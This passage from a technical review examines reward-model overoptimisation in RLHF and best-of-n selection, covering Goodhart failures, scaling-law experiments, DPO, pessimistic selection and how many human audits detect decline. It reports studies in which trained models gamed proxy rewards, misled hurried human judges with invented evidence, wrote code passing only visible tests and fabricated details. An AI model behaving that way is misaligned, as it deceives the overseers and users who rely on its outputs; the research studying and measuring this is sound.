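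Suppose the proxy's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, so that errors above 100 occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces them in 1% of answers instead raises its average proxy reward by about 1.5 points, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the original policy. A policy that produces errors above 10,000 once in 10,000 answers, instead of once in a trillion, gains the same 1.5 points with a divergence of less than 0.002 nats. The same gain therefore requires less divergence as the errors become rarer and larger. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e^(−x), producing errors above x once in x answers gains about one point and requires about one nat of divergence, however large the errors are.

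The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Reinforcement learning improves a policy using answers it has produced, and an answer with a probability of one in a trillion will not turn up. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the rewards were broadly consistent with light tails. When they searched directly for text that one of the models, Starling 7B, would score highly, the best text they found scored only 1.9 points above the average answer and was extremely improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

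A developer can also rule out the problem by capping the reward, but the cap can itself distort the reward, for example in a trading program whose reward should reflect the full size of very large losses.

Light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee that optimisation is safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimisation can raise true reward without limit if errors are both light-tailed and independent of true quality. But Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall with their reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent.

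Selecting harder on a surrogate can lower the true reward even when the surrogate's errors are normally distributed, if the spread of those errors depends on the true reward. Suppose half of a policy's answers are good, with a true reward of 1 and surrogate errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are bad, with a true reward of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate is unbiased for both groups and ranks a good answer above a bad one 81% of the time. Of the answers it scores above 1, 76% are good. Above 2, half are good. Above 3, a score that about one answer in 1,450 exceeds, 98% are bad. As n grows, best-of-n sampling therefore first raises the average true reward and then lowers it below that of a randomly chosen answer.

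More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that if a surrogate's errors are normally distributed and largest at some level of true reward, the true reward of the best-of-n choice converges to that level as n grows, even if that level is below average. In simulations, they found such failures in a setting where the surrogate still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Their tests on real reward models are more reassuring. The tests used public sets of answers that a program can check for correctness, covering five kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions and programming. Failures in the top scores were rare, and all occurred in code generation. However, each prompt had only 32 answers, so these tests can't show what would happen in a search over thousands.

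### A correlation that holds only at the start

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes the change of region in its definition of reward hacking. A proxy counts as reasonable if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the language model before RLHF. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, which is a loss in the sense defined at the start.

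One test case is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when everyone drives normally. The self-driving cars, optimised for average speed, blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. True reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true gain. Measure the proxy P and the true reward T in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy π₀. Without assuming normality, one can write

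P = r·T + √(1 − r²)·E,

where E has variance 1 and no correlation with T under π₀. Now average each term under the optimised policy π. The average of E can be at most √χ², where

χ² = the average, over answers drawn from π, of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1.

This is the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. Rearranging gives

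true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ].

For best-of-n without ties, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. If r = 0.9 and proxy scores are normally distributed, best-of-16 raises the proxy by 1.77 standard deviations, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.66. The Gaussian selection formula used earlier for compilers would predict 1.59. At n = 100, the bound is negative, so it guarantees no gain, while the Gaussian formula predicts 2.26. The results differ only because the Gaussian formula assumes that the relationship between proxy and true scores in ordinary answers continues into the tail.

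The bound allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors, so it can be far too pessimistic about a real surrogate. It also requires knowing r, which takes measurements of the true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues propose using the chi-squared divergence as the penalty during training. Their RLHF experiment used a larger reward model in place of the true objective. The starting policy earned 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. The chi-squared result was more consistent, but the KL result varied by 0.27 between runs, which is more than the gap between the two scores, so the penalties performed about equally well.

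### Coverage and the case for pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use almost the same quantity to ask how well any method can do with an imperfect reward model. They define the *coverage* of a comparison policy π* as

C = the average, over answers drawn from π*, of π*(y)/π₀(y),

which is the chi-squared divergence plus one. If one in 16 of the starting policy's answers is excellent, a policy that gives only those answers, in their original proportions, has C = 16. A small C means that the starting policy already produces such answers fairly often.

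Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model over the starting policy's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret below √C·ε/4 in every case, at least for C of 16 or more. For best-of-n, the regret is at most of the order of

C/n + √n·ε,

leaving out constants and logarithms, for rewards between 0 and 1. The first term falls with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain an excellent answer. The second rises because it is also more likely to contain an overrated one. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the sum is lowest at about n = 220, where it is 0.22. At n = 10,000, it is 1, the entire range of the reward. Huang and colleagues show that the growth with n is real, since for each n there are cases with good coverage in which best-of-n loses nearly that much.

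They therefore propose a *pessimistic* method, which relies less on a high score the rarer the answer is. It draws many answers and calculates a cutoff score λ. It then accepts an answer with a probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds λ, and never accepts one that scores below. This approximates the policy

π(y) = π₀(y) · max( 0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β ),

which is optimal under a chi-squared penalty of strength β. The best-of-n rule has a single setting, n, which controls both how widely it searches and how far it trusts the scores. The pessimistic rule separates the two, because β alone limits how much more likely an answer can become.

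With the numbers above, Huang and colleagues recommend setting β to ε/√C, or 0.0025. No answer can become more than 1/β = 400 times as likely as under the starting policy. In the earlier example, the defective answers had a probability of one in 10,000, so their share cannot exceed 4%, however many answers the method draws. The regret is on the order of √C·ε, or 0.04, which matches the best possible rate.

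The pessimistic method resembles the conservative models used to design robots and chips, but it changes the selection rule rather than the reward model. In experiments on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of the pessimistic method levelled off.

Pessimism is a disadvantage when the surrogate is right about a rare answer, because the same limit of 400 applies to brilliant and defective answers. The recommended β also depends on C and ε, which the developer doesn't know. And if every answer the comparison policy gives is reasonably common under the starting policy, best-of-n achieves nearly the same guarantee with a well-chosen n. The advantage of pessimism is that choosing the wrong number of samples does much less harm. Choosing either n or β well still requires measuring the true objective on some of the answers the search returns.

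## How far reward models have been pushed in experiments

Finding the point where further optimisation starts to do harm requires measuring the true objective at many levels of optimisation. The differences between levels are small, so each level needs many measurements, and human judges quickly become too expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a second, larger reward model, which supplied gold rewards for any answer at little cost.

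### A large reward model in place of people

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The experiment had three stages:

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations, generates pairs of answers. The gold model scores both answers in a pair, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the team set aside a tenth for testing.
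2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, trains on those comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning optimises the policy against the proxy, while the team records both the proxy score and the gold score.

The gold model is larger than any proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

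Gao and colleagues put all the scores on a common scale. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one, and adjusted each proxy's scale to fit the gold model's confidence on held-out pairs. The gap between the proxy and gold scores then measures the shortfall.

### Two curves and their peaks

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple formula when plotted against d = √KL, the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point:

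best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curves and depend on the method and the proxy. (This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the position of the peak, as its height.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25, at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about n = 1,400. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers per prompt. Best-of-n can therefore easily pass its peak, but is very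 unlikely to end up below its starting point if the formula holds.

Reinforcement learning can reach that point much more easily. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula held that far, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best run would lose everything it had gained.

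Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. The one for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must be wrong near that point. They tested the best-of-n formula more strictly. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new results well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

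They also connect the coefficients to the kinds of Goodhart failure described earlier. Independent, normally distributed noise alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but would never make it fall. They therefore attribute the difference in initial slope to noise, and most of the later fall to answers unlike those the proxy trained on. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, since the experiment did not separate the two causes.

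### Larger proxies, more data and a KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the team could use the same α for every proxy, and only β fell as the proxies grew. In that case, a small change in β can change the peak a lot because β appears in an exponent. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 7 nats to 20 and raise its height from 1.4 to 1.8.

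More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Above the threshold, gold scores improved steadily with more data, though Gao and colleagues found no formula for this effect as clean as the one for proxy size.

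"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports weak evidence that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimisation, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more training data. If this holds, developers could use the loss to predict how well a proxy will hold up before optimising against it. But held-out loss is an average, so it can hide errors on the few answers that a long search selects.

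A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

The widely used KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given divergence but left the gold score unchanged, which made the proxy score a less reliable measure of real progress. The penalty also made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

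### Preference training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods adjust the policy on the comparisons themselves. They start from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. Solving it for the reward gives, up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt,

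r(y) = β · log( π(y)/π₀(y) ).

DPO puts this expression into the usual loss for a reward model. The policy then serves as its own reward model, so fitting the comparisons also optimises the policy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that over-optimisation occurs even without a separate proxy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants called IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then judged how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. As divergence increased, this win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the models were often at their best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and got worse over the rest of the first pass.

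The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly did so at all. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but the best-of-n formula, a parabola in d, fitted them about equally well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact form of the curve.

This happens because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers in each comparison. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a prompt with three possible answers, where one judge prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. The loss is lowest when the policy gives those two answers equal probability. It can do this by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving both almost none and putting nearly all of it on the third answer, which nobody compared with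 anything. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

The usual training statistics did little to predict a drop in win rate. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the policy's implied reward in ranking pairs of answers was almost unrelated to the policy's win rate. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

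### What a given number of comparisons can support

None of these experiments tells a developer how much optimisation a dataset of a certain size justifies. Aouad and colleagues address that question with the ceiling introduced earlier. For any policy that uses the comparisons,

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

As before, σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the divergence budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The proof also assumes that the rewards are normally distributed.

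The proof gives two separate limits, and the smaller one applies. For the divergence limit, recall that the model takes the starting policy to be reward-blind, so the reward of its pick is roughly a random draw with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality from information theory then says that a policy at divergence K can gain at most

K/t + t·σ²/2

for any positive number t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2K). This explains why gold scores at first rise roughly in proportion to √KL.

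The data limit depends on how many responses the developer knows anything about. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Every other response has the same expected reward as before, so picking one gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared responses are possible answers to the prompt, and a policy can do no better than pick the one with the highest reward. The highest of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average, which gives the second limit. Noise in the labels doesn't affect the argument.

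If p = 1, every comparison is relevant to every prompt. With 600 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is then 7.1 and the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3 and the ceiling is 5.2 standard deviations, so 500 times as much data raises the best possible gain by just over a third.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get reasonably close to the ceiling. Their construction compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals the full ranking. For M = 300,000, that is 774 responses. The policy then draws a random subset of the relevant ones, no larger than its divergence budget allows, and picks the best. Since the logarithm of √M is half that of M, the ceiling is at most about √2 times the gain when both budgets are large.

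Under the resulting rule, the budget K grows in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one doesn't raise the ceiling. Doubling the number of comparisons raises K by only 0.69 nats, which for best-of-n means doubling n. The rule doesn't give a starting value for K, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. It also can't predict the downturn, because the theory assumes a calibrated proxy, and a calibrated proxy produces no downturn.

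### Testing the square root of the logarithm

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by repeating Gao's design with newer models. The gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts, and the team split each set of responses into 300 pairs. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two (600 comparisons) to all 1,000 (300,000 comparisons). The evaluation used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

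For each proxy, they found the n with the highest average gold reward, then fitted curves to how this peak grows with M. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve explains. Each fit uses best-of-n results from ten datasets of different sizes and has two free parameters.

| Curve | 0.6 billion parameters | 0.6 billion, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
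| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, they don't distinguish √(log M) from log M, which is hard to do over this range of M. If both curves are scaled to meet at M = 600 and M = 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most 4% of the total rise. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M), with R² of 0.989 and 0.972. The noisy labels came from a Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

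The fits test the shape of the curve more than its ceiling. Best-of-8,192 uses about 8 nats, which limits the gain to 4.0 standard deviations regardless of the data. If p were 1, the ceiling would reach this limit at about 1,500 comparisons and stop rising. The measured peaks kept growing past that point, so either p is far below 1 or the proxies were well short of the ceiling. The evaluation prompts were also new, so the proxies had to generalise from other prompts to gain anything. The theory represents generalisation only through p.

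The team located each peak from the gold scores. A developer without a gold model would have to choose n some other way, and would get less than the plotted gain whenever they chose the wrong n.

The study did not test human preferences, actual training of a policy, or datasets in which earlier results determine what to compare next. Besides best-of-n, it tested only an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which reweights the 8,192 sampled responses by e raised to a multiple of their proxy scores. Unlike a trained policy, this method can't produce a response outside the sample.

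### What a gold score leaves out

A gold model is also a learned model and makes errors. If the proxy shares an error, optimisation can exploit it and the experiment will record an improvement. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a proxy with 12 million parameters chooses among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returns the right answer, a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returns an answer about a tornado, and its gold score of −0.34 correctly shows the decline. But best-of-30,000 returns an answer about a pothole, which has a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

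One riddle is weak evidence, and the paper notes that single questions follow the trend less closely than averages do. Gao and colleagues built the gold model and all the proxies on the same architecture, and they acknowledge that correlation between reward models could prevent their results from applying in real settings. Aouad and colleagues took the gold model and the proxies from different model families, which should reduce shared errors, but nobody has measured by how much.

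A panel of judges is a more recent substitute for the true objective. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using a language model that checked each answer against a list of criteria instead of a reward model. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the same answers against the same list. The researchers call this panel a "stronger reference, not ground truth", and report that its members agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another.

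With a weak checker, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. In the medical runs, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected grew from 39% to 65%. The score on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a strong checker, the panel's score kept up with the training reward. But when judges compared answers without the list of criteria, they preferred the original model to the trained one, whose answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The panel had used the same list as the training reward, so its score could not measure qualities the list omitted.

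People are also less consistent than a gold model. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) optimised policies against reward models trained on three kinds of labels, and evaluated each policy with the same kind of judge that had supplied the labels. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell. The same happened with a pool of 13 simulated judges after the team reversed a quarter of their training labels. With a single GPT-4 judge, the win rate did not fall, although GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agree with one another.

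Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which optimisation then exploits sooner. An individual human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall even with perfectly consistent labels, so inconsistency is not the only cause. But an experiment with clean labels can make it look safe to optimise for much longer than it would be with human labels.

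### Measurements with people

The rise and fall first appeared with human judges, two years before the gold-model experiments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of policies against one reward model, with KL penalties from strong to weak. Hired labellers then compared the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers liked them less and less while the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its predictions were the opposite of the labellers' preferences.

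Stiennon and colleagues also had people judge summaries picked by best-of-n from up to 2,048 samples. At the same average proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had moved much further in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later found the same pattern with gold scores, which is some evidence that their substitute for human judgment gives similar results in this respect.

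For the very start of the curve there is now a prediction to test. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that under gentle optimisation the gain in human ratings is approximately

A·√K + B·K.

The first coefficient is A = √2·r·σ, where r is the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. A perfect proxy would reach the divergence limit σ√(2K). The second coefficient, B, describes how the curve bends. When B is negative, the formula has the same shape as Gao's parabola for best-of-n, since K = d².

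Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from a small set of items that several people had rated, then predicted the gain on other items. On summaries, translations and short stories, using both terms gave better predictions than using A alone. But they tested the formula only up to K = 0.10, and choosing the better of two answers already reaches 0.19 nats. A negative B shows that the gain is starting to flatten, but doesn't reliably predict where it will start to fall.

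In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps against reward models fitted to human preferences. One reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements of counselling replies, the other from readers' preferences between stories. Both reward scores kept rising, but on outside benchmarks the counselling score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and the writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

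About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Anyone who read twenty of the stories would have noticed the problem, but the exact size of the decline is uncertain because the benchmarks are substitutes for considered human judgement.

Some failures are much harder for people to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems, both of which had known correct answers. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. After RLHF, their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

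The people also became worse at judging the model's output. On the reading questions, they accepted 70% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 47% for the original model, when the reward model was trained on general chatbot preferences. When the reward model was trained for the task, the figure rose from 41% to 65%. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, where the reward was passing two simple tests, it wrote programs that passed every test the judges thought of but still failed on other inputs. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

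The models had 7 billion parameters, and the judges worked under time pressure without access to the correct answers. But developers collect most preference labels under similar conditions. A gold model trained on such labels would probably reward the same persuasive errors, as would a final check by equally hurried people. In these tasks, hurried human approval was a proxy for correctness, and Wen and colleagues could measure the gap between the two only because someone had already established the right answers with more time or more tests.

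## Noticing the divergence with few true measurements

Suppose a developer can get reliable judgements of a policy's answers from people with enough time and access to the facts, but can afford only a few hundred. That is enough to estimate an average fairly well, and so to reveal a loss or a shortfall, but it reveals rare bad outputs only if the sample happens to include them.

### How many audits it takes

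To detect a loss, the developer compares the average of n audited answers with the starting policy's average, which we can take as known for now. If we measure true scores in standard deviations, the audit average has a standard error of 1/√n. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate reports a fall when the audit average is more than 1.645 standard errors below the starting average. To detect a true fall of δ 80% of the time, the test needs a margin of another 0.842 standard errors. So δ = (1.645 + 0.842)/√n, or

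n = (2.487/δ)².

Detecting a fall of 0.2 standard deviations therefore takes about 155 audits, and detecting a fall of 0.1 takes about 620. If the developer also has to measure the starting average on a separate group of answers, each group needs about 310 audits to detect the 0.2 fall. Disagreement between judges increases these numbers, and doubles them if it adds as much variance as the real differences between answers.

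The proxy can reduce the number of true measurements an audit needs. Because it can score every answer, the audit only has to measure its errors. If proxy and true scores have a correlation of r among the policy's answers, the number of measurements needed falls to 1 − r² of what it would otherwise be, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. But optimisation can weaken that correlation, which removes the saving just when the developer needs it.

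Detecting rare failures takes many more audits. If one output in 1,000 is bad, 300 random audits have about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of finding no bad outputs. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer needs about 3,000 audits. If 300 audits find no failures, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that optimisation has doubled a failure rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 takes roughly 9,000 audits, even if the developer knows the original rate exactly. For example, the harmful answers that InstructGPT's contractors flagged were too rare to compare between models.

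### Auditing the right answers

These numbers apply to audits of the optimised policy's answers. Audits of the starting policy's answers are much less informative, because they rarely include the kind of answer that optimisation selects. Best-of-1,000 returns an answer from the top thousandth of proxy scores 63% of the time, but 300 random answers from the starting policy contain on average only 0.3 such answers. Collecting 155 of them would take 155,000 audits of random answers, or about 245 audits of the answers best-of-1,000 returns.

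Gui and colleagues prove a bound that explains why small tests can look reassuring. If two reward models differ only in how good their top-scoring fraction δ of answers really is, the true reward of best-of-n differs between them by at most

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

of the full range of rewards. For δ = 0.001, this is only 1% at n = 10, so measuring true reward there reveals almost nothing about a fault that could dominate at n = 1,000.

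With best-of-n, the developer can generate the optimised answers before release, because sampling and scoring them requires no labels. Reinforcement learning is harder to check in advance, because the trained policy can produce answers that the starting policy would almost never give.

The audits also have to cover the right prompts. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models of similar size, using the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. But the gold score mostly levelled off, falling by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. An audit of 155 answers would miss a fall of that size about two times in three.

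The damage was much greater on particular kinds of question. The Llama policy originally answered 35% of a set of factual questions correctly. After training against a Llama-based reward model, it answered 2% correctly and left 98% unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Policies trained against a Qwen-based reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases when asked about studies, laws or companies that did not exist, compared with 83% to 95% of cases before training. Neither reward model checked facts; the Llama-based one rewarded a show of diligence, and the Qwen-based one rewarded confident detail. Wang and colleagues found these changes by writing special test questions, since the ordinary prompts rarely asked about things that don't exist.

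### When the audit set becomes a target

A developer who audits every checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) and keeps the best one is also optimising on the audits. Suppose that 20 checkpoints are equally good and each gets 155 separate audits. Each checkpoint's average score then has a standard error of 0.08 standard deviations, and the highest of the 20 averages overstates the true score by 0.15 on average, which is most of the 0.2 fall that the audits were supposed to detect. This bias is called the optimizer's curse, and it also makes a superoptimizer's winning program look faster than it is.

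The error can also make the score appear to decline when it hasn't, because later readings are compared with an inflated peak. Wang and colleagues found this in simulated training runs whose gold score never fell. Subtracting the final score from the highest of many noisy readings gave an apparent fall of 0.09 standard deviations on average. Averaging neighbouring readings first reduced this to 0.02.

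Repeated tests produce false alarms in the same way. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate runs on fresh audits at each of 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% for a policy that never gets worse.

Reusing the same audited prompts at every checkpoint makes the comparison less noisy. But every decision based on those prompts, such as when to stop or which KL penalty to use, favours settings that happen to do well on them. The developer can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint with one set of audits and estimating its quality with a separate set. Once audit results are used in training, their source is also no longer a neutral measure of success, so Wang and colleagues switched to outside judges when they trained policies partly on gold scores.

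### Stopping when the evaluation falls

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule for platforms that run many training jobs. The platform evaluates each policy at regular intervals, stops a run when its evaluation score falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint.

All the runs used to test the rule were simulated, with artificial score curves. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it kept rising apart from noise. The table compares the rule with two alternatives.

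| Rule for stopping a run | Bad runs caught | Healthy jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point in training | 100% | 64.5% |

Of the runs the evaluation rule stopped, 98.3% were bad. The loss rule did much worse because simulated training loss levelled off at about the same point in good and bad runs. The healthy runs appear to include kinds of training other than RLHF that never over-optimise. If only healthy RLHF runs were counted, the evaluation rule's false-alarm rate would be roughly 2.5%.

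The results depend on how precisely the platform can measure quality. A pass rate based on 100 answers has a standard error of up to 0.05. With that much noise, the rule caught 88.9% of the bad runs and stopped 7.2% of the healthy jobs. With a standard error of 0.12, which corresponds to about 17 answers, it caught 69.6% of the bad runs and stopped 14.0% of the healthy jobs.

Waiting for two falls also delays stopping. The simulated platform evaluated RLHF runs after every 15% of training, so a run that peaked two-thirds of the way through would usually stop at about 90%. The rule saved 9.9% of the planned computing time. Evaluating every 5% raised the saving to 24.1% but required three times as many evaluations.

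The simulation leaves out a common kind of run, in which quality levels off without falling, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Even when a policy isn't changing, three independent measurements of it will come out in falling order one time in six, and six measurements will include two consecutive falls about 52% of the time. Stopping such a run loses little quality, but the alarm would not show that the policy had got worse. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing check is a test on records of real training runs.

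### Finding where a larger n stops helping

For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues use audits to choose n. Their method starts from what one more sample contributes. The extra answer changes the result only if it has a higher proxy score than all the others so far, so its value depends on whether the new winner is really better than the old one. With Q(u) again standing for the average true reward at proxy quantile u,

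V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) · Q′(u) du.

The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n answers all score below quantile u and the next one scores above it. It peaks at u = n/(n + 1), so at n = 99, whether another sample helps depends mostly on the slope of Q near the 99th percentile. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V has at most one peak. The developer can then stop at the first n where the estimated gain from another sample is zero or negative.

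Gui and colleagues find reward models at risk by computing the *tail excess*, the average true reward of the top-scoring answers minus the average for all answers. A negative value means a top-scoring answer is, on average, worse than a random one. They split the prompts into two halves. If the tail excess is negative in one half, they use that half to choose a limit on n and the other half to check whether the limit helps.

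In their tests on real reward models, they took the top four of each prompt's 32 answers as the tail. The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, and these were the code generation failures mentioned earlier. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. Three other reward models were best at n = 1, so any selection made the results worse. One of these, Nemotron, had 340 billion parameters, so a reward model's size alone does not prevent the problem.

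Compared with always using n = 32, the limits improved accuracy by about 9 points across the six combinations but by less than one point across all 65, because most needed no limit.

The tail excess was very good at predicting where a limit would help. In 98.3% of comparisons between a case where the limit helped and one where it did not, it indicated a higher risk for the first. The figure for ordinary ranking accuracy was 97.2%, and the difference could easily be chance because only nine of the 130 test cases clearly benefited from a limit. The spread of the top proxy scores, which needs no labels, was useless for this purpose.

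The method needs a lot of labels for a small audit. Having people label all 32 answers to each of 100 prompts would take 3,200 judgements. Labelling only the top four answers to each prompt and another four chosen at random would take about 800.

### Sorting failures by kind before training

Auditing the starting policy can still be useful if the developer knows what kind of failure to look for. Luo and colleagues show that a small labelled sample could have predicted the rise in wrong-drawer failures in the *CRITICHACK* experiments. The good overall accuracy of the reward model, Robometer, had hidden the problem.

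Their check follows from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β. For a class of outcomes c, such as wrong-drawer failures, let p(c) be its share of the policy's attempts. When optimisation is weak, the relative growth in that share is approximately

(1/β) · (average proxy reward within c − average proxy reward overall).

On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. The large gap between 0.61 and 0.32 predicts the growth in wrong-drawer failures, although the small gap between 0.64 and 0.61 looks more like the warning.

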